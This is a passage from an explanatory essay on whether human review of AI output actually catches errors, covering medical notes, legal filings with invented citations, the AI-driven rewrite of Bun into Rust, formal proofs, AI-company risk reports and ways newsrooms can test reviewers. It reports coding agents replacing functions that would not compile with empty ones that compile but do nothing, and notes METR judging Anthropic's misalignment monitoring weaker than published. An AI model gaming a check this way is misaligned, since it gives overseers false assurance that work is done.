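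Many clinicians like the drafts even though they save little time. In another pilot in the same review, 162 clinicians spent as long reading and writing as before, but those who answered the surveys reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings and perceived relief across its 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Correcting a text may be less tiring than starting with a blank page. Sharma's surgeons said that when they wrote from scratch, they worried about forgetting something, a worry that a draft relieves whether or not it is complete.

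The pilots at San Diego and in the Netherlands used GPT-4, and newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate drafts for 51 messages. Perceived editing effort, on a four-point scale where lower is better, was 2.38 for drafts from Epic, whose record system many hospitals use, and about 1.4 for drafts from a hospital-run system using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study did not measure editing time. Better drafts should reduce the time doctors spend rewriting, but doctors still have to read them.

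### Why review worked better for dictated notes

Doctors seem to save time when AI drafts their notes on a patient's visit. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that included the time doctors spent editing. Sixteen found that AI reduced documentation time, and the exception was a study of inbox messages. In one small orthopedic study, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, editing an AI note took 55 seconds and writing a note from scratch took 81. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check the note against a fresh memory, much as reporters at Bergens Tidende check summaries of their own stories.

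Human review can also remove most of the errors in a machine's notes. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after two people had reviewed each note. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that turn consultations into notes, cites these figures and attributes the drop to human review.

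Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organizations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcripts by replaying the recordings, sometimes at different speeds, and counted the errors in each version.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
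|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Researchers can estimate the catch rate because the original drafts survive, which nobody can do for CNET. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. The doctors then removed about half of the clinically significant errors that remained, but only 29% of all remaining errors.

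The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who received only the errors that a professional had already missed. But they overlooked some obvious ones. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Such marks, like the leftover chatbot sentence on Space Daily, suggest that nobody read the final text carefully. Other doctors clearly read their notes, since they added information to 59 of them.

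The researchers counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note, which includes mistakes that affect only billing. They compared the notes with what the doctor had said, so a wrong dose that the doctor dictated did not count as an error. When two people marked errors in the same notes, each missed about 22% of those the other found, so the true totals are probably somewhat higher.

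The transcriptionists had several advantages over a doctor with a full inbox. They could check the text against a recording. A doctor can't check a reply to a patient this way, because the right answer depends on what is wrong with the patient. Correcting text was also the transcriptionists' job, while doctors have to fit it in between patients. The errors were frequent, at nearly 38 per note, so the transcriptionists were unlikely to get used to clean text. Many errors were also easy to spot, such as "cereal" for "serial".

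The newer tools that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed record the consultation, and a language model then selects what goes in the note. The doctor usually checks it without a transcriptionist's help. Most of the errors are omissions, which the doctor can find only by remembering the conversation or going back to the recording or transcript, and some products delete both. In Zhou's study, transcriptionists reduced the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%, and the doctors' own review then reduced it to 7.8%.

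## Lawyers and programmers who approve AI output

A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a cited court decision exists. Lawyers still file AI drafts that cite invented decisions, so the time it takes to check can't be the only reason reviewers miss errors. Time is a bigger obstacle for programmers, because AI agents can write more code in a day than a person could properly read in weeks.

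### Invented cases in court filings

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the law supports the filing's arguments. The signature is a review statement like CNET's, except that a judge can punish a lawyer who makes it falsely.

The best-known failure is Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* attributes the penalty to the lawyers' failure as gatekeepers and their decision to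 "double down".

Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls naively assuming that publicity about the case would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since compiled a list of court decisions from around the world that found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases on the list in May 2025. The list had 212 cases when Jones (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recommended it to a mailing list that July, and 1,455 on May 17, 2026.

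The list had reached 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It grew by about four cases a day between July 2025 and May 2026, and by five a day after that.

That total includes people who represented themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. Riana Pfefferkorn, in an analysis for Stanford that Willison quotes, blames their large share on the price of legal help, which leaves people dependent on free or cheap AI tools. These litigants may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or how to check that a case exists. A lawyer was involved in 587 American entries, and only 116 of those record a professional sanction.

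The number of entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. This doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful about checking, because more of them now use AI, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases. The United States has more than a million lawyers, and nearly all of them may be checking their citations. The list shows that three years of fines and publicity haven't ended the problem, but it can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

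### Three lawyers and one brief

A federal case in Delaware shows how an invented citation can get past several people. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge found AI-generated legal authorities in a brief that three lawyers had worked on. The last to work on it was the local counsel, a Delaware lawyer working with the other two. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

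The judge found that all three, including the local counsel, had violated the rules of professional conduct, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two. Receiving the brief late didn't excuse the local counsel from his duty, but that and his candor may have helped him avoid a fine. He could easily have become a moral crumple zone for the other two.

Any of the three could still have looked up the authorities at the last minute, at least if the brief had a normal number of them. The report doesn't establish whether each assumed that another had done it, as seems to have happened with the Sun-Times reading list.

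In another case, the lawyer at fault led his firm's subcommittee on AI. Brinsa writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm had rules for using AI and that over 200 of its staff had received training. The lawyer's brief cited real decisions but quoted words that weren't in them. When he learned this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the decisions in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and didn't sanction the firm.

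He almost certainly knew that AI makes things up. His errors also took more work to find than an invented case, because a search for the case name would have succeeded. A checker would have had to open each decision, look for the quotation, and read enough to see whether the decision supported the argument. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes another error of this kind, in which ChatGPT invented police testimony that a checker could have caught only by consulting the trial record.

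### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

Suppose a brief cites 20 decisions and each takes two minutes to look up. At $300 an hour, the check costs $200 of a lawyer's time. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among American entries that involve a lawyer and give a dollar figure. If the lawyer considers only the money, the check is worth doing when there is at least a 7% chance that the brief contains an invented case and the court notices. A lawyer who has filed many AI drafts without trouble may think the chance is far lower.

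This calculation makes skipping the check look more sensible than it is, because it leaves out the risk of suspension, the harm to the client and the embarrassment of appearing in a public order. A lawyer who bills by the hour can also charge the client for the 40 minutes. These lawyers seem more likely to have wrongly believed their drafts were free of errors than to have weighed the risk and accepted it. When the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment was told that errors were rare, it made the same mistake and looked up too few figures.

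Some of that misplaced confidence may come from the tool's brand, since a lawyer might reasonably expect a legal publisher's software to cite only cases in its own database. In Farris, a 2026 appeal that Vaquill describes, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product owned by the same company as the legal database Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Most entries don't record which tool the lawyer used, so it's not possible to tell from the list whether such products are safer than ChatGPT.

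Lawyers sometimes find an error and leave it in. Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, noticed the error before a hearing, didn't alert the court, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the invented decisions but kept the legal claims that relied on them, which the court called a coverup. The dollar figure in that case, $110,204.38, is the largest in the American lawyer entries.

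Crabill had already caught the error, so better checking wouldn't have helped. He needed a reason to admit it. Courts have tried to provide one by being more lenient with lawyers who admit their errors. In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been "more forthcoming". An editor who starts to doubt an approved article after publication also has to decide whether to admit a possible error, though with less at stake.

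### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It was written in the programming language Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory themselves. After years of crashes and memory leaks, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, decided to try moving it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes.

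Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes converting Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic sells the model, employs Sumner, and had owned Bun since December 2025. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Under one engineer, up to 64 AI agents at a time converted them in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day.

The change added about 1,009,000 lines in all. At 400 lines an hour, one engineer would need about 2,500 hours, or 315 eight-hour days, to review every line carefully once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand. A full review would have taken much of the time saved, and Sumner relied mostly on other checks.

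He first spent three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, one agent converted a file and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent applied the corrections.

One of the problems they found was in new code that had compiled and looked plausible. The program handed a piece of memory to another component, which would close it slightly later, but the new code released the memory straight away. The component would then have used memory no longer reserved for it and released it a second time.

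The next check was Rust's compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. It reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. However, about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory rules. Many of these sections connect Bun to components written in other languages.

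The last and probably most important check was Bun's existing test suite. A software test runs part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on the new version unchanged. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. After all the tests passed on every platform and Sumner confirmed by hand that they had really run, he merged the new code into the main project.

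People still did some of the reviewing. Sumner watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days, compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions to prevent it. For example, agents told to make the code compile had replaced some functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones that compiled but did nothing.

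### What the tests and AI reviewers missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. His team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, one line both added a file to a list and checked that this had worked. Rust removes that type of check, and everything inside it, from the version users receive. The file was therefore never added, which broke a feature in some projects that updates a web page while a developer edits it. The debug version, which programmers use to look for faults, worked normally. Someone reading the two versions side by side would have seen two nearly identical lines, so reading every line might not have caught this mistake either.

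Another regression would have been easier to spot. The agents had left a number in the code that stores long file names, with a comment describing it as a stand-in. The number cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A reviewer who reached that line would have had a good chance of noticing the comment, but it was one line in about a million.

The tests could only catch errors that someone had thought to test for. One menu in the new version misspelled the package name oxfmt as "oxfmtr". Anyone looking at the screen could have seen the extra letter, but apparently no test checked the menu's text.

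The second AI reviewer may also have added less than a second reviewer should. Both reviewers were copies of the same model, so they probably tended to miss the same things, as the pairs in Wolfe's search experiments may have. Sumner doesn't report how many errors each reviewer caught, but somebody could try to count them, because many of the individual changes record the review that prompted them.

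Nineteen regressions is few for a program of this size, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. The count includes only regressions that people had found by July 8, when the new version was still available mainly as a preview. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had been running on the new Bun since mid-June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". This evidence suggests that a review that left much of the code unread produced a good result.

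It worked under unusually good conditions, though. Gergely argues in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a test suite good enough that passing it means the program works. The reviewers also had a complete source to check against, because they could compare each new file with the Zig file it came from. In this respect the port was more like the Norwegian story summaries than CNET's explainers.

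A new feature has no older version to compare it with, and often no tests. If the same model writes both the feature and its tests, both can contain the same misreading of the request, and the tests will pass. Someone has to work out independently what the software should do, and that person may also have a backlog. Gergely's newsletter lists concern about a "massive increase in code review load" as a new trend among software engineers.

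People had much less to review after the merge. Sumner's team set up software that feeds unusual inputs to parts of Bun day and night to look for crashes. It ran those parts 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed. That is few enough to read closely, which isn't realistic with a million lines.

### Approving an agent's requests

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. The pressures that weaken an editor's review also affect these approvals. Nearly all requests are harmless, so the user gets used to agreeing, and refusing one delays the work.

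A person can't approve every action when dozens of agents are working. In the busiest hour of the Bun project, the agents saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds. They also fixed compiler errors while Sumner's team slept.

A permission request may also lack the information needed to judge it. About two minutes into the full conversion, one agent ran a command that sets unfinished work aside, and others ran commands that bring such work back or discard it. The agents shared a folder, so they interfered with each other's files. Programmers use these commands every day, and a user who saw one would probably have approved it, because the danger came from what the other agents were doing.

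Sumner told the agents never to use those commands. Some of the later tests used huge amounts of memory or started thousands of processes, and he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" for these, so he had the operating system limit the memory and processing power a test could use. Enforced limits work even when nobody is paying attention, but they cover only what someone thought to restrict. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

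### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid most of this problem by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. It does this equally well for ten steps or ten million, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Unlike Bun's tests, which each cover one example, a proof covers every case its statement describes.

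A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example. It holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

a^n + b^n = c^n

for any whole number n greater than 2. Suppose an AI produces a long formal proof, but the statement at the top covers only n = 4, a much easier case that Fermat himself proved. The computer would correctly accept the proof. Someone who read only the word "accepted" would think that the famous theorem had been proved, while someone who read the one-line statement would see that it hadn't.

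The statement could also include contradictory assumptions, such as that n is both greater than 2 and less than 2. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof would be valid but worthless. A mathematician should therefore check the assumptions and confirm that the proof doesn't rely on an unproved claim added along the way. This can be slow in advanced subjects, where definitions can be long and subtle, but it usually takes far less time than following the proof.

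This division of labor suits AI output well, because the work left for people doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Programmers can use it for software when they can state exactly what a program must do, though writing that statement is often the hard part. It is much less useful for a news article. A formal statement could express the car-loan formula, but checking whether a senator said something requires evidence from outside the text.

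### Human review inside AI companies

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, including code for building and testing newer models. The companies still describe review as one of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of code changes among its "blocking interventions", along with measures such as running models in restricted computer environments, and distinguishes these from monitoring that examines a model's activity afterwards.

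"Code review", like "reviewed by an editor", can describe many different jobs. Anthropic's Bun team reviewed a million-line change using tests, AI reviewers and an engineer who read part of the code. Ideally, a person would read every line of a small change to a security system.

Programmers can at least check whether code runs. Much AI safety research has no such test, so people have to judge whether it is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experienced researchers agree on these judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. For each question, four researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

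Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that the researchers were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a human expert would match the chosen answer 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

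The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and reviewers would probably agree less often on an ordinary set of proposals. The estimate also compares scores that may come from different people. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs could be checked that way. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

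Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others had simpler causes, such as one researcher misreading a proposal at first. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. Experts with more time might agree more often. But the gains from discussion suggest that a single reviewer's approval of a research plan is weak evidence, even from an expert who has read it.

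Anthropic's Risk Report also assesses the danger from misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a filter meant to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons had an eleven-month gap that the company hadn't noticed earlier.

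METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and the training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

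The conclusion in Anthropic's report may therefore be correct even though the evidence for it is inadequate. The reviewers worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Later reviewers have had better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to tell readers that important evidence was missing, but readers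 can't check most of that evidence themselves.

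## How to test whether a review was real

A newsroom can learn much more about its own reviews than a reader or regulator can, because it has the drafts, the published articles and the people who checked them. It can look for evidence that the review took place, plant known errors in drafts, give the same draft to two reviewers, or audit a sample of its published articles.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with direct tests of whether reviewers catch faulty output. Many organisations would probably start with a checklist, which typically asks whether reviewers have had training or can stop the system. A checklist is easy to complete, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch anything. A direct test can show that, for at least one task, but it needs people who know how to run experiments. CNET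 might well have passed a checklist in 2022, since it had editors with relevant expertise, a plagiarism checker and a promise to fact-check everything.

### Traces of a check

A publishing system can record how long an editor had a draft open, what they changed and which documents they opened. It can also require a link for each claim.

| Trace | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
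| Time spent | An approval too fast for anyone to have read the text | The clock also runs while the editor is at lunch |
| Edits made | Whether the editor changed facts or only wording | An accurate draft needs few edits, and an editor can polish a bad one without fixing its errors |
| Sources opened | Whether the editor had the evidence on screen | An editor can open a report without reading it, or check a fact by telephone |
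| A link for each claim | Which claims have no source | The linked page may not support the claim |

These traces are better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was real. A 1,000-word article takes about four minutes to read, so an editor who approved it after 40 seconds can't have read it all. But an editor who took 20 minutes may have spent the whole time on style. In Biro's test, at least four doctors edited each faulty draft and left the error in.

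Managers can also look at how often a reviewer approves drafts unchanged. According to Data Protection Report, companies' regular risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system.

An unbroken run of approvals is more suspicious when more of the drafts are faulty. Suppose a careful editor recognises 65% of faulty drafts. If one draft in ten is faulty, that editor would approve 100 in a row only about once in 800 tries. If one in a hundred is faulty, the chance is slightly better than even. A long run of approvals therefore becomes weaker evidence of careless review as the tool improves.

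Editors who know the company counts minutes or edits can log the minutes and make the edits without checking anything. Source links are harder to fake if a second person opens ten at random and checks whether each page supports the sentence that cites it.

### Planting known errors

A newsroom can measure a reviewer's catch rate by putting errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewer finds. Airports test security officers in a similar way every day. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer reports it, and gives the officer feedback. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these images. At many airports, officers who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before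 they return to screening.

In a newsroom, someone other than the reviewer would check a draft thoroughly, then change a few facts and put it in the reviewer's normal queue. The changes should resemble the model's own mistakes, such as a different official's name or a figure with the same number of digits. Whoever made the changes would keep a list of them and compare it with the reviewer's corrections.

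Suppose the reviewer catches 13 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 65%. The exact binomial method, which the University of York describes for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 85%. A reviewer with this result may catch most errors or fewer than half. If the reviewer catches 65 of 100, the interval narrows to 55% to 74%.

The calculation treats each error as a separate trial, so it's better to spread 20 errors over 20 drafts than over two. An editor who hurries through one draft may miss every error in it, and ten errors in one article would look odd.

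A single catch rate can hide an important weakness. An editor who finds all ten wrong digits but only three of ten missing or misinterpreted facts scores 65% overall. The newsroom should count each kind of error separately. It should also include some drafts without errors, because otherwise an editor who queries every sentence would get a perfect score.

The test gives too high a catch rate if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI research papers, one at a time. People judged that 34% of the contradictions in a sample of 50 didn't fit coherently with the sentences around them. A reviewer could notice the poor fit without checking any facts. The airport test has much the same problem. Officers rated 34% of the test images as badly placed or unrealistic, for example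 because a gun lay on top of a small purse.

Counting the errors a reviewer catches can also make the reviewer look worse than they are. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on one such test, a trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. Richard Smith, a former BMJ editor, has described sending 300 reviewers a paper with eight planted errors and said that nobody found more than five. One of those reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look further if the journal wanted more. He had given the journal good reason to reject the paper, but would have scored at most three out of eight. A newsroom should therefore count a faulty draft as caught if the editor rejects it outright.

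### Keeping planted errors out of print

Airports test screeners with guns that exist only in the X-ray image, so a missed one never reaches an aircraft. A newsroom can get the same protection by planting errors in a copy that its publishing system can't release. When the editor approves the copy, the system shows which planted errors they missed. Someone then transfers the editor's corrections of real errors to the original draft, which is published. Labeling the copy "test" would be a weaker safeguard because someone would have to notice the label, and the editor would also know it was a test.

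A newspaper can also plant errors in articles it has already published. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers planted ten errors in each of five papers already published in the journal Neurology. They had permission from the journal and the papers' corresponding authors, and they published the full list of errors. However, editors may remember their own newspaper's articles or find the correct versions online.

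The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also recommends planted anomalies in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It recommends using them regularly, but only where they don't harm anyone or impair the reviewers' work. A hospital could meet that condition by testing doctors on copies of messages that the system can't send to patients.

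Planting errors may improve the review. Airports use the projected images partly because real weapons are so rare that officers would otherwise seldom see one. Of the remedies tried in Wolfe's search experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. Reviewers may therefore catch a larger share of errors in a month with testing than in a month without it.

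The result also goes out of date. An editor who has learned one model's habits may be worse at catching the next model's errors. The EDPS wants institutions to reassess human oversight whenever they update the automated system.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A newsroom can estimate how many real errors are still in a draft, which planted errors don't measure, by asking two people to check it separately. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 14 different errors.

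The mathematician George Pólya published a simple way to estimate the total in 1976. Ben's list works as a test of Ana, who found 8 of his 10 errors, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the errors in the draft, her 12 are 80% of the total, which must be 15. In general,

total = a × b ÷ c

where a and b are the numbers of errors each person found and c is the number they both found. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, also gives a formula for the number both missed, (a − c) × (b − c) ÷ c. For Ana and Ben this is 4 × 2 ÷ 8, or one error. Demographers were using the same estimate long before Pólya, according to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, which traces it to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar.

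The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. Its standard error is about 1.4 by a standard approximation, so the draft could easily contain 17 errors. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves a guarantee of the formula's accuracy, but the guarantee is very conservative. For two people as good as Ana and Ben seem to be, a draft would need about 10,000 errors before the theorem guaranteed an estimate within 20% of the truth 95% of the time. The formula is usually more accurate than the theorem guarantees, but it is still more useful for a batch of drafts than for one article.

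It also assumes that the two people miss errors independently, meaning that an error Ana missed is no harder for Ben to find than any other. Suppose the draft really contains 20 errors, and five of them concern loan interest, which neither Ana nor Ben understands. Their lists could be the same as before, and the formula would still give 15. Reviewers who miss the same things make the estimate too low, so it is better to use two people with different expertise. Two copies of the same AI model, like the reviewers in the Bun project, are a poor choice.

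The estimate can also be too high. If Ana concentrates on figures and Ben on quotations, they may share only four errors, and the formula gives 30. If they share none, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Correcting text that was not wrong also inflates the estimate, because it lengthens one list without adding to the overlap.

If Ben looks at Ana's marks and copies all 12, the formula gives a total of 12 errors, and both seem to have found everything. The system should therefore hide each person's marks until both have finished.

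The EDPS recommends having more than one person independently check decisions with serious consequences, and recording how often the reviewers disagree. Most newsrooms couldn't afford two full checks of every draft, but they could check a random sample twice.

### Auditing what was published

An audit starts with a random sample of published articles. Someone who didn't review them checks each one against its sources and counts how many contain an error that got past review.

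Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of 60 articles and finds no errors. The audit can't rule out that about 5% of the newsroom's articles contain errors, because at that rate a sample of 60 would still be clean about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 60 articles, that is 5%. To show a rate below 1%, a newsroom would need about 300 clean articles.

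Checking a few articles can expose a bad review process. CNET corrected 41 of its 77 explainers. Someone who checked three of them at random, as thoroughly as CNET later did, would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one that needed correcting.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every faulty article. If the auditor recognises only 65% of them, the true rate could be as high as about 7.5% even when a sample of 60 comes back clean. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, a simulation study, raises the same problem for science, where an auditor often can't tell that a finding is false because nobody has published a failed attempt to repeat it. The study suggests that auditors could look for mistakes they can establish from documents, for example by comparing the outcomes a medical trial reported with those listed in its protocol.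 A project that did this for 67 trials found differences in 58. Newspaper auditors could similarly compare quotations with recordings and figures with the original tables.

Editors who know in advance which articles the auditor will check can take more care over those, and an auditor who samples mostly sports briefs learns little about court reports. The EDPS gives checking 10% of logged decisions as an example and wants the sample to include different outcomes. In a newsroom, that could mean sampling each subject separately and including some drafts that editors rejected.

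A clean audit doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the articles, since the AI tool may have written accurate drafts that the editor approved without checking. If the newsroom keeps the original drafts, an auditor can compare them with the published articles to see how many errors the editors fixed. If the auditor finds 40 errors in the drafts and ten of them are still in the published articles, the editors caught 75% of them.

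### Making a real check affordable

A newsroom that fails these tests can ask its editors to try harder or make reviewing easier. The EDPS argues that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is poorly designed and shouldn't be used until it is fixed. If editors have to repair most drafts, the newsroom has probably given AI the wrong task.

One change is to have the author of a story check the AI's summary of it. Reporters at Bergens Tidende can do this in a couple of minutes at most because they already know what their own story says. But a reporter who got a fact wrong will also approve it in the summary, so the original story still needs its own check.

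A narrow task also helps. Jan Stian Vold of Bergens Tidende told Trattner that the paper's summaries of finished stories "almost never" contain made-up information. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at the newspaper's owner, Schibsted Media, said such errors were "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI content in general, so both may be right.

Fjell-Ljom, a small local newspaper in Norway, has used AI on more than a hundred stories since January 2026, including to draft articles and summarise documents. Its editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, and a colleague write in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026) that the errors arose where the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided where a person must check. Their remedy is to decide beforehand what the AI may do and which sources it gets. The newspaper prefers fixed rules to generative AI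 when rules can do the job.

Attaching the sources to a draft saves an editor from searching for them. It works best if the tool shows the exact passage behind each claim, so the editor can compare two sentences instead of reading a 40-page report. The editor still has to read enough of the report to see whether the passage was taken out of context.

Limiting the number of drafts an editor reviews protects the time needed to check each one. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties while someone is reviewing. The limit should be based on how long a proper check takes. If it takes 34 minutes, an editor can check 12 drafts in a seven-hour shift. A limit of 50 would meet a requirement to have a limit but leave about eight minutes per draft. The newsroom can plant errors at different workloads to find the point at which editors start catching a smaller share of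 them.

### Letting a machine check first

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes around 200 articles a day, and an AI model generates a suggested headline, search terms and similar details for each one. Trattner reports that a second model checks these suggestions before a journalist sees them. Other newsrooms use the same system, and across all of them the second model rejected roughly one attempt in six in October 2026. The journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

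This saves journalists from reading many suggestions that the system has already rejected. But the rejection rate doesn't measure what share of faulty suggestions the system catches. Nobody has published how many of the rejected suggestions were really faulty, or how many faulty ones got through. A person could estimate both by checking random samples of the rejected and accepted suggestions. Headlines and search terms are also short and can be compared with the article, so the result may not carry over to whole articles.

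Some machine checks are much simpler. When Fjell-Ljom asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the answer several times contained quotations, though the minutes had none. Vold and her colleague found that having the model then check the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. Ordinary software could go further and reject any word-for-word quotation that doesn't appear in the source, but it would still pass a real quotation attributed to the wrong person.

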